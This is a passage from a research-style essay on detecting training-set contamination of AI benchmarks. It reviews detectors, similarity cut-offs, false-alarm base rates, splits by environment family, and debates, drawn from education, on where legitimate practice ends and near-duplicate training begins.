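An outsider who can't see the training set can't use these methods, and can only examine the model for signs that it was trained on a given test item. Many detectors check whether the model assigns a text unusually high probability. This suits training that imitates text, but reinforcement learning rewards good results rather than particular words.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, propose a method called Self-Critique that looks for a different sign. During reinforcement learning, a model often settles on one way of solving a problem it has practiced, and it may find it hard to leave that path. The test has three steps:

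1. The model solves the problem.
2. The tester shows the model its own solution and asks for a different one.
3. A program compares the model's uncertainty at each token of the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, it flags the problem as one the model has probably practiced.

The program measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has probability 1, and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. The method needs token probabilities but no access to the model's weights, and the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step were nearly enough.

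Tao and colleagues tested it on models they had trained on known problems. The average AUC over four sets of mathematics and logic problems was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The detectors designed for other kinds of training averaged between 0.42 and 0.59, and guessing would give 0.5. Some of the tests were small. AIME has 30 problems a year, half of which went into training, so the AUC of 0.72 on the 2025 problems has a standard error of about 0.09. Detection was weaker when the problems had probably also leaked during pretraining.

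Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, examine the model's internal representations instead. They remove key information from a problem, measure how the representations change at each layer, and compare these changes with those for similar problems and for rewordings. They expect a model that has practiced the problem to show a larger shift when the information is removed and a smaller one when only the wording changes. The method needs the model's internal states, so an outsider can't apply it to a model available only through a company's interface.

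Gwak and colleagues compared detectors on three openly released models whose training data is known.

| Detector | AUC, Eurus | AUC, LIMR | AUC, Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Predictability of the text (perplexity) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

No detector works well on all three models, and Self-Critique falls below chance on two. The test is also questionable because, for each model, it compares 30 problems from the training data with 30 from AIME 2026, so a detector could succeed by telling older problems from new ones. This might explain why perplexity does well on two of the models here, though it did no better than chance in most of Tao and colleagues' tests. A fairer comparison would draw both groups at random from the same source.

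The Kernel Divergence Score, from *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025), rates a whole benchmark rather than single problems. Gwak and colleagues describe it as measuring how fine-tuning on the benchmark changes the similarities among the embeddings of its items. Fine-tuning should change these similarities less if the model has already seen the items. This method also requires access to the model, because the tester has to train it.

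Later training can hide evidence that a model was trained on test items. Wang and colleagues found that detectors could often recognize the test items used in a model's fine-tuning at first, but became less accurate after the model underwent even brief reinforcement learning on clean data.

These experiments all used questions with short answers. On an ML research task, Self-Critique would need two complete attempts, each of which could take hours, and the output of the agent's tools would also affect the agent's uncertainty. Flags on single tasks would also be unreliable. In its best result, on LIMR before further training, LaRA found 46% of the practiced problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If a developer had trained on one of MLE-bench's 75 tasks, a detector with these rates would miss that task more often than not and wrongly flag about four others.

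## Turning similarity scores into a cut-off

Developers usually turn similarity scores into decisions by setting a cut-off and removing, or sending to a reviewer, any training environment that reaches it. No single cut-off works for every measure. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) gives an example with two embedding models. With BGE-small, a cosine of 0.71 is a strong match. E5-small gives most unrelated pairs about 0.85 and needs a cut-off of about 0.92 for equivalent results. A developer who used 0.8 for both would miss real matches with BGE-small and flag most unrelated pairs with E5-small.

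### Calibrating on pairs with known answers

To learn what a score means, a developer can score three groups of pairs:

- known copies, which the developer makes from evaluation tasks by rewording the instructions and splitting the data again
- different tasks from the same benchmark
- unrelated tasks

If every copy scored higher than every other pair, any cut-off in the gap would work. Usually the groups overlap, as in these invented results for 100 pairs of each kind:

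| Cut-off | Known copies flagged | Same-benchmark pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 55 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 2 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.7 separates copies from unrelated tasks fairly well, but it also flags 20 pairs of tasks from the same benchmark. Whether those are mistakes depends on what the developer wants to remove. Two image contests from MLE-bench may share a template, so training on one could help with the other even though neither is a copy of the other.

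The copies should also be as varied as real ones. A developer who only rewords instructions may set a cut-off that misses translations.

The unrelated group can include undetected copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) addresses this problem when testing whether a model has memorized a book. The test sets its cut-off from the highest score in a control book published after the model's training data ends. But a new book may quote older texts the model has seen, so the researchers read the highest-scoring control passages and drop those they can confirm as reused. A developer should likewise read the highest-scoring "unrelated" pairs, because a single undetected copy could make the cut-off far too high.

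A cut-off based on the highest control score depends on one pair. *SynthSentry* (2026), which looks for machine-written text in training data, starts instead from a false-positive budget, the share of clean data that the test may wrongly flag. With a budget of 1%, the cut-off is the score that only 1% of clean samples exceed. This doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. The method uses one set of clean samples to build the score and another to set the cut-off, because using the same samples for both would distort the measured error rates.

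Each layer needs its own cut-off. *CalibForge* (2026), which generates terminal tasks for training, compares instructions and test code separately, using the Jaccard index on runs of five tokens, with a cut-off of 0.30 for instructions and 0.45 for test code. Two 100-word instructions reach 0.30 when they share 45 of their 96 runs. Before comparing, the developers remove boilerplate and replace web addresses, file paths and numbers with placeholders, so a copy with new numbers still matches. They combine these scores with other evidence, such as shared output paths and overlapping test functions, and remove any task flagged against any of three benchmarks.

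### Weighing the two kinds of error

A low cut-off discards useful environments, and a high one lets copies through. Let q be the probability that an environment with a given score is a copy. Removing it is the better choice when

$$q>\frac{c_{\text{discard}}}{c_{\text{discard}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where c_discard is the cost of losing a useful environment and c_miss is the cost of keeping a copy. If a missed copy is 20 times as costly, the developer should remove anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being one, or about 5%. At that point, about 19 of every 20 removals are mistakes, and the rule is still worth following. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%.

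The harm done by a poorly chosen cut-off depends on the training set and the benchmark. Discarding a few thousand problems matters much less to someone with a million short mathematics problems than discarding even a few dozen does to someone with 200 hand-built research environments. A missed copy distorts the score more on a small benchmark. One task accounts for 4.5 percentage points on MLE-bench Lite but less than 0.1 on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems.

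Xin measured both kinds of error for mathematics problems, using 448 of the 594 reviewed pairs for calibration and holding out the other 146 to check whether the results carried over to new training collections and benchmark questions. Before reviewing any pair, Xin decided to choose the lowest of five cosine cut-offs at which at least 90% of the flagged calibration pairs were real duplicates, counting uncertain cases as errors, but none of the five met this target.

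In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates. Recall is the share of real duplicates found by an earlier search that the rule also flags. Both leave out uncertain flags.

| Rule | Precision, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Items removed from 1,673,514 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or similar wording | 18% | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
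| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.85 | 11% | 28% | 97% | 7,701 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 21% | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.98 | 21% | 70% | 30% | 1,106 |
| Exact match or a language model's verdict | 95% | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

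The rules failed to reach 90% partly because of how Xin defined them. Every cosine rule also flags whatever the wording rule flags, and more than four in five of the calibration pairs that the wording rule flagged were not real duplicates. By Xin's weighted counts, those errors would have kept precision below about 45% even if the cosine had found every real duplicate and nothing else. But the embeddings also did poorly. Only about a third of the calibration pairs that a cosine cut-off of 0.95 added were real duplicates.

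A cut-off taken from another project may not work well. In the held-out results, precision at a cut-off of 0.90 was 22% on one set of pairs and 67% on the other, even though the embedding model and subject were the same.

The last rule uses a language model's judgments on borderline pairs, with strict fallback limits for pairs the model hasn't judged. It performs much better than the other rules, but if uncertain cases count as errors, it also misses the target on the calibration pairs, at 81%.

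Checking one flagged pair isn't enough to decide whether to remove the training item, because an item that isn't a copy of one benchmark problem may be a copy of another. Xin therefore took 80 items and reviewed every match found for each. The 0.80 cut-off would have removed 59 of them, 52 by mistake. This cut-off removes less than 1% of the full collection, so a developer who cared only about catching copies might accept that loss. The better argument against it is that the rule that uses a language model had nearly the same recall and removed a twelfth as many items. Xin trained no models, so the effect of either rule on training is unknown.

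### Rare copies and false alarms

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if copies are rare enough. If r is the share of pairs that are duplicates, s the share of duplicates that the judge catches and f the share of other pairs that it wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged pair is a duplicate is

$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+f\,(1-r)}$$

This illustrative calculation uses s = 96% and f = 5.5%, from Spiesberger and colleagues' tests of their judge on short programming problems. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training environments and 75 evaluation tasks, and 30 of the 75,000 pairs are near-duplicates. That is 4 in 10,000, the same as the researchers' estimate of how often a training example duplicates a given MBPP problem.

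| Pairs that the judge sees | Share that are near-duplicates | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75,000 | 0.04% | 29 | 4,123 | 0.7% |
| The 10 nearest environments for each task (750) | 4% | 29 | 40 | 42% |
| The nearest environment for each task (75) | 40% | 29 | 2 | 92% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Only the share of near-duplicates changes, because an embedding search has first discarded most of the unrelated pairs. A share of 40% is realistic for MBPP, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that about 40% of its top 0.1% of matches by cosine similarity were duplicates.

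The first row is probably too pessimistic, because 5.5% is the judge's worst error rate on non-duplicates and most of the 75,000 pairs would be easier to rule out than the pairs in that test. But even with a false-flag rate of 0.1%, only 28% of the flags would be correct.

The other two rows are optimistic because they assume the search puts every near-duplicate on the list. In Olmo 3's training data, the nearest match was often not a duplicate even when a lower-ranked match was. A longer list misses fewer duplicates but brings back false alarms. A second judge can help remove these. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the pairs the first model flagged. If a second judge had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would raise the share of correct flags from 42% to 93% for the list of 750. Two language models probably share many of their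 mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Searching a larger pool

The highest similarity that a search finds tends to rise with the number of environments, even if none of them is related to the evaluation task. If an unrelated environment scores above the cut-off with probability p, the chance that at least one of n environments does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 environments and more than 99.99% for 100,000.

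For the next table, we assume that cosine similarities between an evaluation task and unrelated environments follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both values are invented, and the distribution of real scores may well have a different shape.

| Environments searched | Average highest cosine | Average number above 0.7 | Cut-off for a 5% chance of any false match |
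|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.79 |

A cosine of 0.7 would be a strong reason for suspicion in the smallest pool but unremarkable in the largest, so a report of the highest similarity should include the number of environments searched. To compare pools of different sizes, a developer can repeatedly draw random samples of equal size. In TEV-Gym's check, for example, the developer would draw 17 training environments at a time to match the 17 other tasks in ALE-CM.

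Raising the cut-off for a larger pool keeps false alarms down but misses more real copies. A near-copy of E with a cosine of 0.75 is just as close to E in a pool of 100,000 as in a pool of 100. If the developer can run a judge, it's better to keep the cut-off low and have the judge review the longer list.

### A check in three stages

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a check that relies mostly on rankings instead of numerical cut-offs. The developers generated 1,535 terminal tasks and trained a model to imitate recorded solutions to them. They then compared each task's instructions with the problem text of 3,251 evaluation instances in 12 groups, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, customer-service tasks and school mathematics.

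| Stage | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spans | Any identical text, or any shared run of 13 or 14 tokens, counts as overlap | No matches |
| Near-duplicate retrieval | For each group, take the top 10 pairs by TF-IDF cosine, the top 5 by Jaccard index on 5-grams and the top 5 by shared 8-grams that include mathematical symbols | 190 pairs after removing repeats |
| Semantic assessment | A language model, gpt-5.6-luna, reads both descriptions in full and answers "clean", "contaminated" or "uncertain" | 190 clean |

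The 8-gram search found 405 overlapping pairs, 210 of them with a set of cipher puzzles. The developers didn't treat these as contamination, because short runs of symbols are often common formulas. In the last stage, the judge compared the tasks' goals, starting conditions, data, constraints and completion criteria. Under its instructions, a renamed task is contaminated if the distinctive details and solution structure stay the same, but tasks that merely share tools or a common way of working are not. By that standard B would probably be clean, since little about its structure is distinctive.

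This order makes sense given the base-rate problem, because the judge reviews only the most suspicious pairs. But the shortlist contains only 190 of about 5 million possible pairs. Those 190 pairs can involve at most 190 evaluation instances, so at least 94% of the instances had no pair reviewed. Only 15 of the pairs involved any of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Shortlisting the nearest few training tasks for every evaluation instance, instead of for every group, would have covered all the instances.

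All three retrieval methods also depend on shared wording, so a reworded copy would probably never reach the judge. The check didn't cover data files or graders, and it included no known copies to test whether the judge would recognize one.

RSI-Exam, the evaluation closest to ML research, isn't among the 12 groups compared, so the check doesn't rule out overlap with the four RSI-Exam tasks the developers gave the trained model. One of these tasks was to estimate friction on the seabed from tide measurements. With 12 hours of research time per task, the trained model scored 8 to 27 points higher than the original model on a 0-to-100 scale, in one run per task.

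### From pairs to a whole training set

A reader of a benchmark score wants to know about the whole training set. The highest similarity is not enough, because it ignores how many similar environments there are and how often the agent practiced in them. For an evaluation task t, a developer could add up the attempts in every environment whose similarity to t reaches the cut-off c:

$$X_t=\sum_{e:\,s(e,t)\ge c} n_e$$

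Here s(e,t) is the similarity of environment e to the task, and n_e is the number of attempts that the agent made in it. Three invented training sets show why all these figures are useful:

| Training set | Highest similarity to E | Environments at 0.5 or above | Attempts in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One close copy, rarely used | 0.95 | 1 | 8 |
| One close copy, often used | 0.95 | 1 | 800 |
| Many moderately similar environments | 0.65 | 200 | 1,600 |

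The number of attempts can overstate the practice, because a copy that the agent always fails contributes little under GRPO.

A training environment that closely copies one task can invalidate the result on that task while barely changing the benchmark score. If an agent always fails one of MLE-bench's 75 tasks and then learns to win a medal on it every time, its medal rate rises by 1.3 percentage points. If 200 moderately similar environments raise its chance of a medal on every task by 5 percentage points, its medal rate rises by 5 points, and this can happen even if no environment looks suspiciously similar to any one task.

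The same number of repetitions can affect models differently. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on four duplicates per mystery, Olmo showed no benefit on the other mysteries after five passes, but Qwen3.5-9B was already 12.6 points ahead of its clean run.

Variety may matter too. After ten passes, Olmo scored 51.2% on the other mysteries with exact copies in its training data and about 62% with altered copies, compared with 51.0% after clean training. But the difference between the two kinds of copy wasn't statistically significant, and both Qwen models gained about as much from exact copies as from altered ones.

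### Splitting by environment family

A developer who builds both the training and the test tasks can avoid some of these decisions by keeping all the tasks from a family of environments on the same side of the split. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split. It trains agents to recover from tool failures, such as timeouts and missing records, in 557 environments modeled on real online services. Each environment has its own database and tools, and 60 tasks that use them.

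One of the services is for booking hotels. If a developer put 48 of its tasks in training and 12 in the test, the test might contain no copies of training tasks, but the agent would already know the database, the tools and the order in which to call them. For example, it would have learned to keep track of the search session that a room rate belongs to. The test would partly measure familiarity with this service. Splitting by family prevents that without a similarity score.

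The training method relies on this kind of carry-over. Dong and colleagues extract recovery rules from some tasks in an environment and use them to guide reinforcement learning on different tasks in the same environment.

For ML research, a family could be all the tasks made from one dataset or seed. SandMLE's 912 valid tasks come from 60 seeds, about 15 per seed, so with a random split, nearly every test task would share a seed with a training task.

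Splitting by family depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between families. Two hotel services with different names could end up on opposite sides of the split even if their tools are nearly the same. Gym-Anything's grouping by a judge's ratings can catch such pairs, at least if the judge compares tasks across services. Splitting by family also can't remove overlap with someone else's benchmark. To address that overlap, Dong and colleagues check their generated instructions and recovery rules for near-duplicates of benchmark instructions and tool descriptions.

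### The four environments on every measure

The values below are invented to fit the descriptions of A to D, on the assumption that A's developer left the image files unchanged and that nobody removed the general rules C shares with E. The last row is the gain on E minus the gain on a control set of tabular-data contests.

| Similarity to E | A: same images | B: synthetic roads | C: leaf disease | D: sales table |
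|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, words in instructions | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Share of E's 13-grams found | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of E's image files found | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader code, shared fingerprints | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solution code, shared fingerprints | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cosine, full instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Cosine, summaries without the subject | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
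| Distance between datasets (0 = identical) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Not applicable |
| Experts' average rating, 0 to 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Extra gain on E from training, in points | 15 | 3 | 6 | −2 |

The measures agree only on D, which ranks last or tied for last on every measure that has a value for it. Its extra gain is negative because practice repairing tables helps slightly with the control contests.

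A is closest to E on seven of the ten measures. C is closest on the other three, which all use the wording of the full instructions. B is second closest on grader code and on the summaries without the subject, but its images are the farthest from E's. The experts gave B and C the same average rating and disagreed mainly about B.

The choice of measure therefore matters more here than the exact cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 on the cosine similarity of the full instructions removes A and C, while a cut-off of 0.9 on the summaries removes A and B. Only the file comparison, the dataset distance, the experts' ratings and the training experiment separate A from the rest by a wide margin.

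## Whether a line separates legitimate practice from near-duplicate training

Measurements can show what environment B and task E have in common, but not how much overlap is acceptable. Two developers could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether it was fair to train on B before testing on E. At least five positions on that question are defensible. Educators have debated versions of several of them since the 1980s, when American states began to judge schools by test scores and teachers came under pressure to raise those scores.

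### A line at solutions that carry over

One position is that a real line exists, and that training crosses it when a solution to the environment also solves the evaluation task. On this view, a benchmark score should show whether an agent can work out a solution, and an agent that has already learned one that works has nothing to work out. Training on such an environment is therefore copying, however different it looks from the evaluation task.

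A falls on the wrong side of this line, because a finished script for A works on E once someone corrects the file paths.

B could be a near-copy of E for one agent and harmless for another, depending on which script each agent learned to write. Hand-written features that earn full reward on B may fail on E, but a script that fine-tunes a pretrained image network might do well on both.

A bigger problem is that a strict version of the rule would forbid the practice that teaches the most general solutions, because those carry over to the most tasks. The network script, for example, would work on C, on a contest to tell cats from dogs, and on most other image contests, so a developer would have to remove nearly all image contests from training before testing on E.

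Adding a baseline can fix the rule. Suppose a script written for the unrelated cats-and-dogs contest gets an AUC of 0.93 on E, one written for B also gets 0.93, and one written for A gets 0.98. Only the excess over the cats-and-dogs script would count as copied, which is zero for B and 0.05 for A. This treats both sensibly, but it makes the line a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how large an excess is acceptable.

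W. James Popham, an American researcher on educational testing, drew a similar line for schools. His article *Teaching to the Test*, written for the educators' association ASCD, contrasts teaching the items on a test with teaching the knowledge or skills they represent. Teaching the items includes practice on clones of them. In one of his clones, only the kind of fruit and the eater's gender differ from the original, so both require exactly the same thinking.

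B's instructions are a clone of E's in Popham's sense, but its data isn't. The images in an ML task largely determine which method works, so replacing tissue with asphalt can change the solution, whereas replacing one fruit with another doesn't change how a student solves the problem.

A narrower version of this position puts the line at the test items themselves. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), which is about choosing mixtures of fine-tuning data, separates related tasks or capabilities from the leakage of individual evaluation examples. This distinction works well for short questions, where it is clear what counts as an example, but in E an example could be the whole task or a single image. If it is the whole task, A is merely related to E, because A's instructions and split are new, but if it is a single image, A leaks every example in E.

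### Cut-offs as conventions

Another position is that legitimate practice and near-duplicate training lie on a continuum. Suppose a developer replaces E's images one at a time with images from another hospital. No single replacement turns a copy into legitimate practice, but after several thousand, none of the original data is left. If every step is that small, any cut-off is a convention.

*Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests* (Mehrens, 1989) describes such a continuum for schools, with seven points that Mehrens and Kaminski had proposed the same year. The counterparts in the last column are only analogies.

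| Practice in schools | Where it falls, according to Mehrens | Possible counterpart for an agent tested on E |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction on the district's objectives, without reference to any test | Always ethical | Varied programming and data work, including D |
| Test-taking skills | Typically considered ethical | Writing valid submissions and keeping to time limits |
| Objectives chosen after looking at a variety of tests | Within the line for most purposes | Contests of many kinds, chosen after looking at several benchmarks |
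| Objectives that match those of the coming test | Depends on what people infer from the score | Image classification contests with other metrics and file formats |
| The same objectives, in the test's own format | At or beyond the line | B and C |
| A published parallel form of the test | Never ethical | A |
| The test itself | Never ethical | E |

Educators didn't agree on where to draw the line. Popham (1991), in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices*, asked 172 teachers, administrators and school board members to judge five practices. Across six groups of respondents, 52% to 83% approved of regular lessons that use only the test's own item format, which Popham rejects, and 6% to 36% approved of practice with items copied from the current test, which he calls cheating. The respondents attended his workshops, so they may not represent educators in general. But they had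 all read descriptions of the same two standards before answering, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to a lack of shared criteria.

Popham's first standard is that test preparation must not violate professional ethics, for instance by using a stolen copy of the test. The second is that it must not raise scores without also raising students' mastery of the content the test samples. The second standard requires no measure of closeness. It closely resembles comparing the gain on a target benchmark with the gain on a control, and A would fail it if training on A raised the score on E and nothing else. But Popham doesn't say how much mastery has to rise. Read literally, the standard would pass a practice that adds 20 points to the score and only 2 points' worth of mastery, which few people would accept.

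So the continuum seems real, but it doesn't make every case doubtful, and A and D are still easy to tell apart. A line set by convention can also be fair. A voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but people accept it because they know it in advance and it applies to everyone. A limit on similarity could work the same way if developers announced it before training and used the same measures for every model.

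Some developers already use such rules. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, the makers of Tulu 3, an openly described language model, exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. The makers of Flan, an earlier collection of instruction data, removed 44 whole tasks because they were related to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Tulu 3's rule tests for overlapping examples and Flan's for related tasks, so a dataset could pass one and fail the other.

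The effect of a percentage limit also depends on the size of the benchmark. Under a 2% limit, a training set could include one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions (1.3%) but not two (2.7%). If the developer tested only on the 22 Lite competitions, even one copy would exceed the limit (4.5%). A developer can estimate how many copies a given limit would miss, but can't use such estimates to decide whether related tasks should count.

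Anyone who knows the limit in advance can stay just below it, for instance by rewording the instructions. One remedy is to announce what counts as a copy but let an outside reviewer choose the measures after the developer has finished the training set. Similarly, Daniel Koretz, who studies the inflation of school test scores, has proposed training inspectors to look for inappropriate test preparation, according to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*. An inspector of training environments would need access to their files.

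### What people infer from the score

Mehrens also claims that where the line falls on his continuum depends on the conclusion people want to draw. If parents only want to know whether a child can do the kinds of problems on this test, it is fine to teach exactly those kinds. Usually they want to know something broader, such as how the child will do at another school next year. For these broader purposes, Mehrens allows lessons on objectives drawn from a variety of tests, but not on objectives matched to the test the child will take.

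The same reasoning applies to E. A hospital that wants a classifier for these particular slides has no reason to object to A, since practice on the same images is useful. If the claim is "this agent does well on Kaggle-style tasks", A is unfair and B is probably fair, because B is a Kaggle-style task on a different subject. If the claim is "this agent can do new ML research", even B is a problem, because a contest can stand in for research only if we assume that an agent that handles an unfamiliar contest can also handle an unfamiliar research problem. An agent that has practiced on hundreds of similar contests may do well without much ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

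Even a few training examples can undermine a claim as strict as "zero-shot", which means that a model can do a task without having seen examples of it. *Task Contamination* (2023) examines models that developers had described this way. It searches the fine-tuning data of two early chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of its test tasks. In one of these tasks, RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE and Alpaca's contained none. Vicuna did 10.6% better on RTE than LLaMA, the model both were built from, while Alpaca did 3.1% better. Vicuna and Alpaca differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. But Vicuna's result still can't be called zero-shot, even though the 33 examples don't matter to someone who only wants to know how accurately it does RTE.

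This position explains why people who agree on all the facts about B may still disagree about how to judge it. But it would also allow a developer to train on whatever raises the score and afterwards choose a claim narrow enough to make the training fair. Readers will tend to draw the broad conclusion anyway, because "62% on MLE-bench" will be repeated much more often than a sentence about which layers the training environments share with the benchmark.

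The best answer is to decide first what the benchmark result is meant to show. A benchmark's makers usually say what they want to measure, and a developer can judge the training set against that. MLE-bench is meant to measure ML engineering, so most practice on other Kaggle contests is fair. NatureBench is meant to measure the ability to invent methods. On this view, MLExpert's practice on tasks built the same way as NatureBench's weakens its NatureBench result more than its Kaggle practice weakens its MLE-bench result.

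### The same preparation for every model

The positions so far all require someone to decide which training was acceptable. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) instead proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. The paper considers training on the test data wrong, but considers training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the evaluation to shape the training, acceptable or at least unavoidable. It also holds that outsiders can't reliably detect training on the test task, and that this training distorts comparisons because some models get more of it than others.

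Their example is the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

To test the proposal, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of them yet tuned for chat. They split the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then on mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

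$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c_e is the point on the log scale of C at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

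The newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same data for three epochs. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the difference was half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models led simply because they had more practice. In one, the researchers created the gap by training some older models on the task data but not others, then removed it by training both groups. In the other, they changed the format of two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had almost no lead in the usual format, which scores answers by the probability the model assigns to each as a continuation of the question. A lead appeared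 when the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does.

| Groups compared | Benchmark | Gap before equal training | Size of gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 |
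| Newer and older models | ARC Challenge, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

The change of format is the most convincing evidence. The questions and answers stayed the same, so leaked test items can't easily explain why the newer models led in one format and not in the other. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. The equal training for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag also used the MMLU practice questions, so it needed to resemble those benchmarks only in format.

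The case is weaker for GSM8K, because equal training would also close the gap if newer models had really become better at mathematical reasoning and 600,000 practice problems could teach older models the same skill. The procedure removes any lead that practice can supply, whether it came from familiarity with the test or from a skill worth having. It therefore measures how good a model is after preparation, which is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway than to someone who wants to know what it can do now.

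*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores, so a ranking may depend on which preparation dataset the tester picked. For specialized benchmarks, such as one on clinical decisions, experts would have to write the training examples at considerable cost. The paper instead proposes preparing models with reinforcement learning at test time, which doesn't need a training set.

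Doing this for ML research agents, with reinforcement learning on 500 environments and eight attempts at each, would take 4,000 attempts per model. At MLE-bench's limit of 24 hours on one GPU, that is up to 96,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 years on a single GPU, not counting the compute for the language model itself. With small synthetic tasks like SandMLE's, the total would be far lower, about 670 GPU-hours if each attempt took ten minutes. A shared public set of such tasks seems feasible for open models. For closed models, the laboratory would have to do the training and others would have to trust the result.

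Identical environments also don't guarantee equal preparation, since MLExpert's medal rate rose with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and fell with another. A tester who used a single algorithm for every model might favor the models it suited. If the tester skipped the practice environments and used the benchmark's own grader as the reward, every agent would be training on the test, as Yang and colleagues' small model did.

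Equal preparation also wouldn't remove every kind of advantage. If all agents practiced on environments like B, an agent that had already trained on B would lose most of its lead. But an agent that had trained on A would still benefit from having learned which network works best on E's own images. Equal preparation can offset the advantage from a shared template, grader or genre, but shared data still has to be found and removed.

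### Closeness as the aim of development

The last position is that there is nothing to correct, because developers want agents that are good at the work people need, and good benchmarks collect examples of that work. A developer whose training environments resemble a good benchmark is therefore training agents on the right things. An essay in Inside Higher Ed makes a similar argument about education, that teaching to the test is good as long as it is the right test.

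Some researchers openly use similarity to benchmarks to choose training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize documents in the top 10% and by default kept the highest-scoring tenth of the text. Similarity isn't always enough, since Spiesberger and colleagues found no comparable gain from similar texts that weren't duplicates. But if matching the data to the target makes a model better at work that people want done, it would be odd to tell developers not to do it.

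The usual reply is that the benchmark then stops measuring what it used to. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that matching a test closely to the curriculum doesn't protect it from inflated scores. Koretz explains in Education Week (2008) that scores can become inflated even when the test has the right content, if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw. Some of the most serious documented cases of inflation come from Kentucky's KIRIS, a testing program based on the state's standards.

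Suppose, for example, that ML research consists of ten kinds of work and a benchmark tests four of them. An agent succeeds 40% of the time at each. After training aimed at the benchmark, it succeeds 80% of the time at the four tested kinds and 45% at the other six. The benchmark score has risen by 40 points, while the average over all ten kinds has risen by 19, from 40% to 59%. The improvement is real and the training was worth doing, but a reader who treats the benchmark as a representative sample of ML research will overestimate the progress by 21 points.

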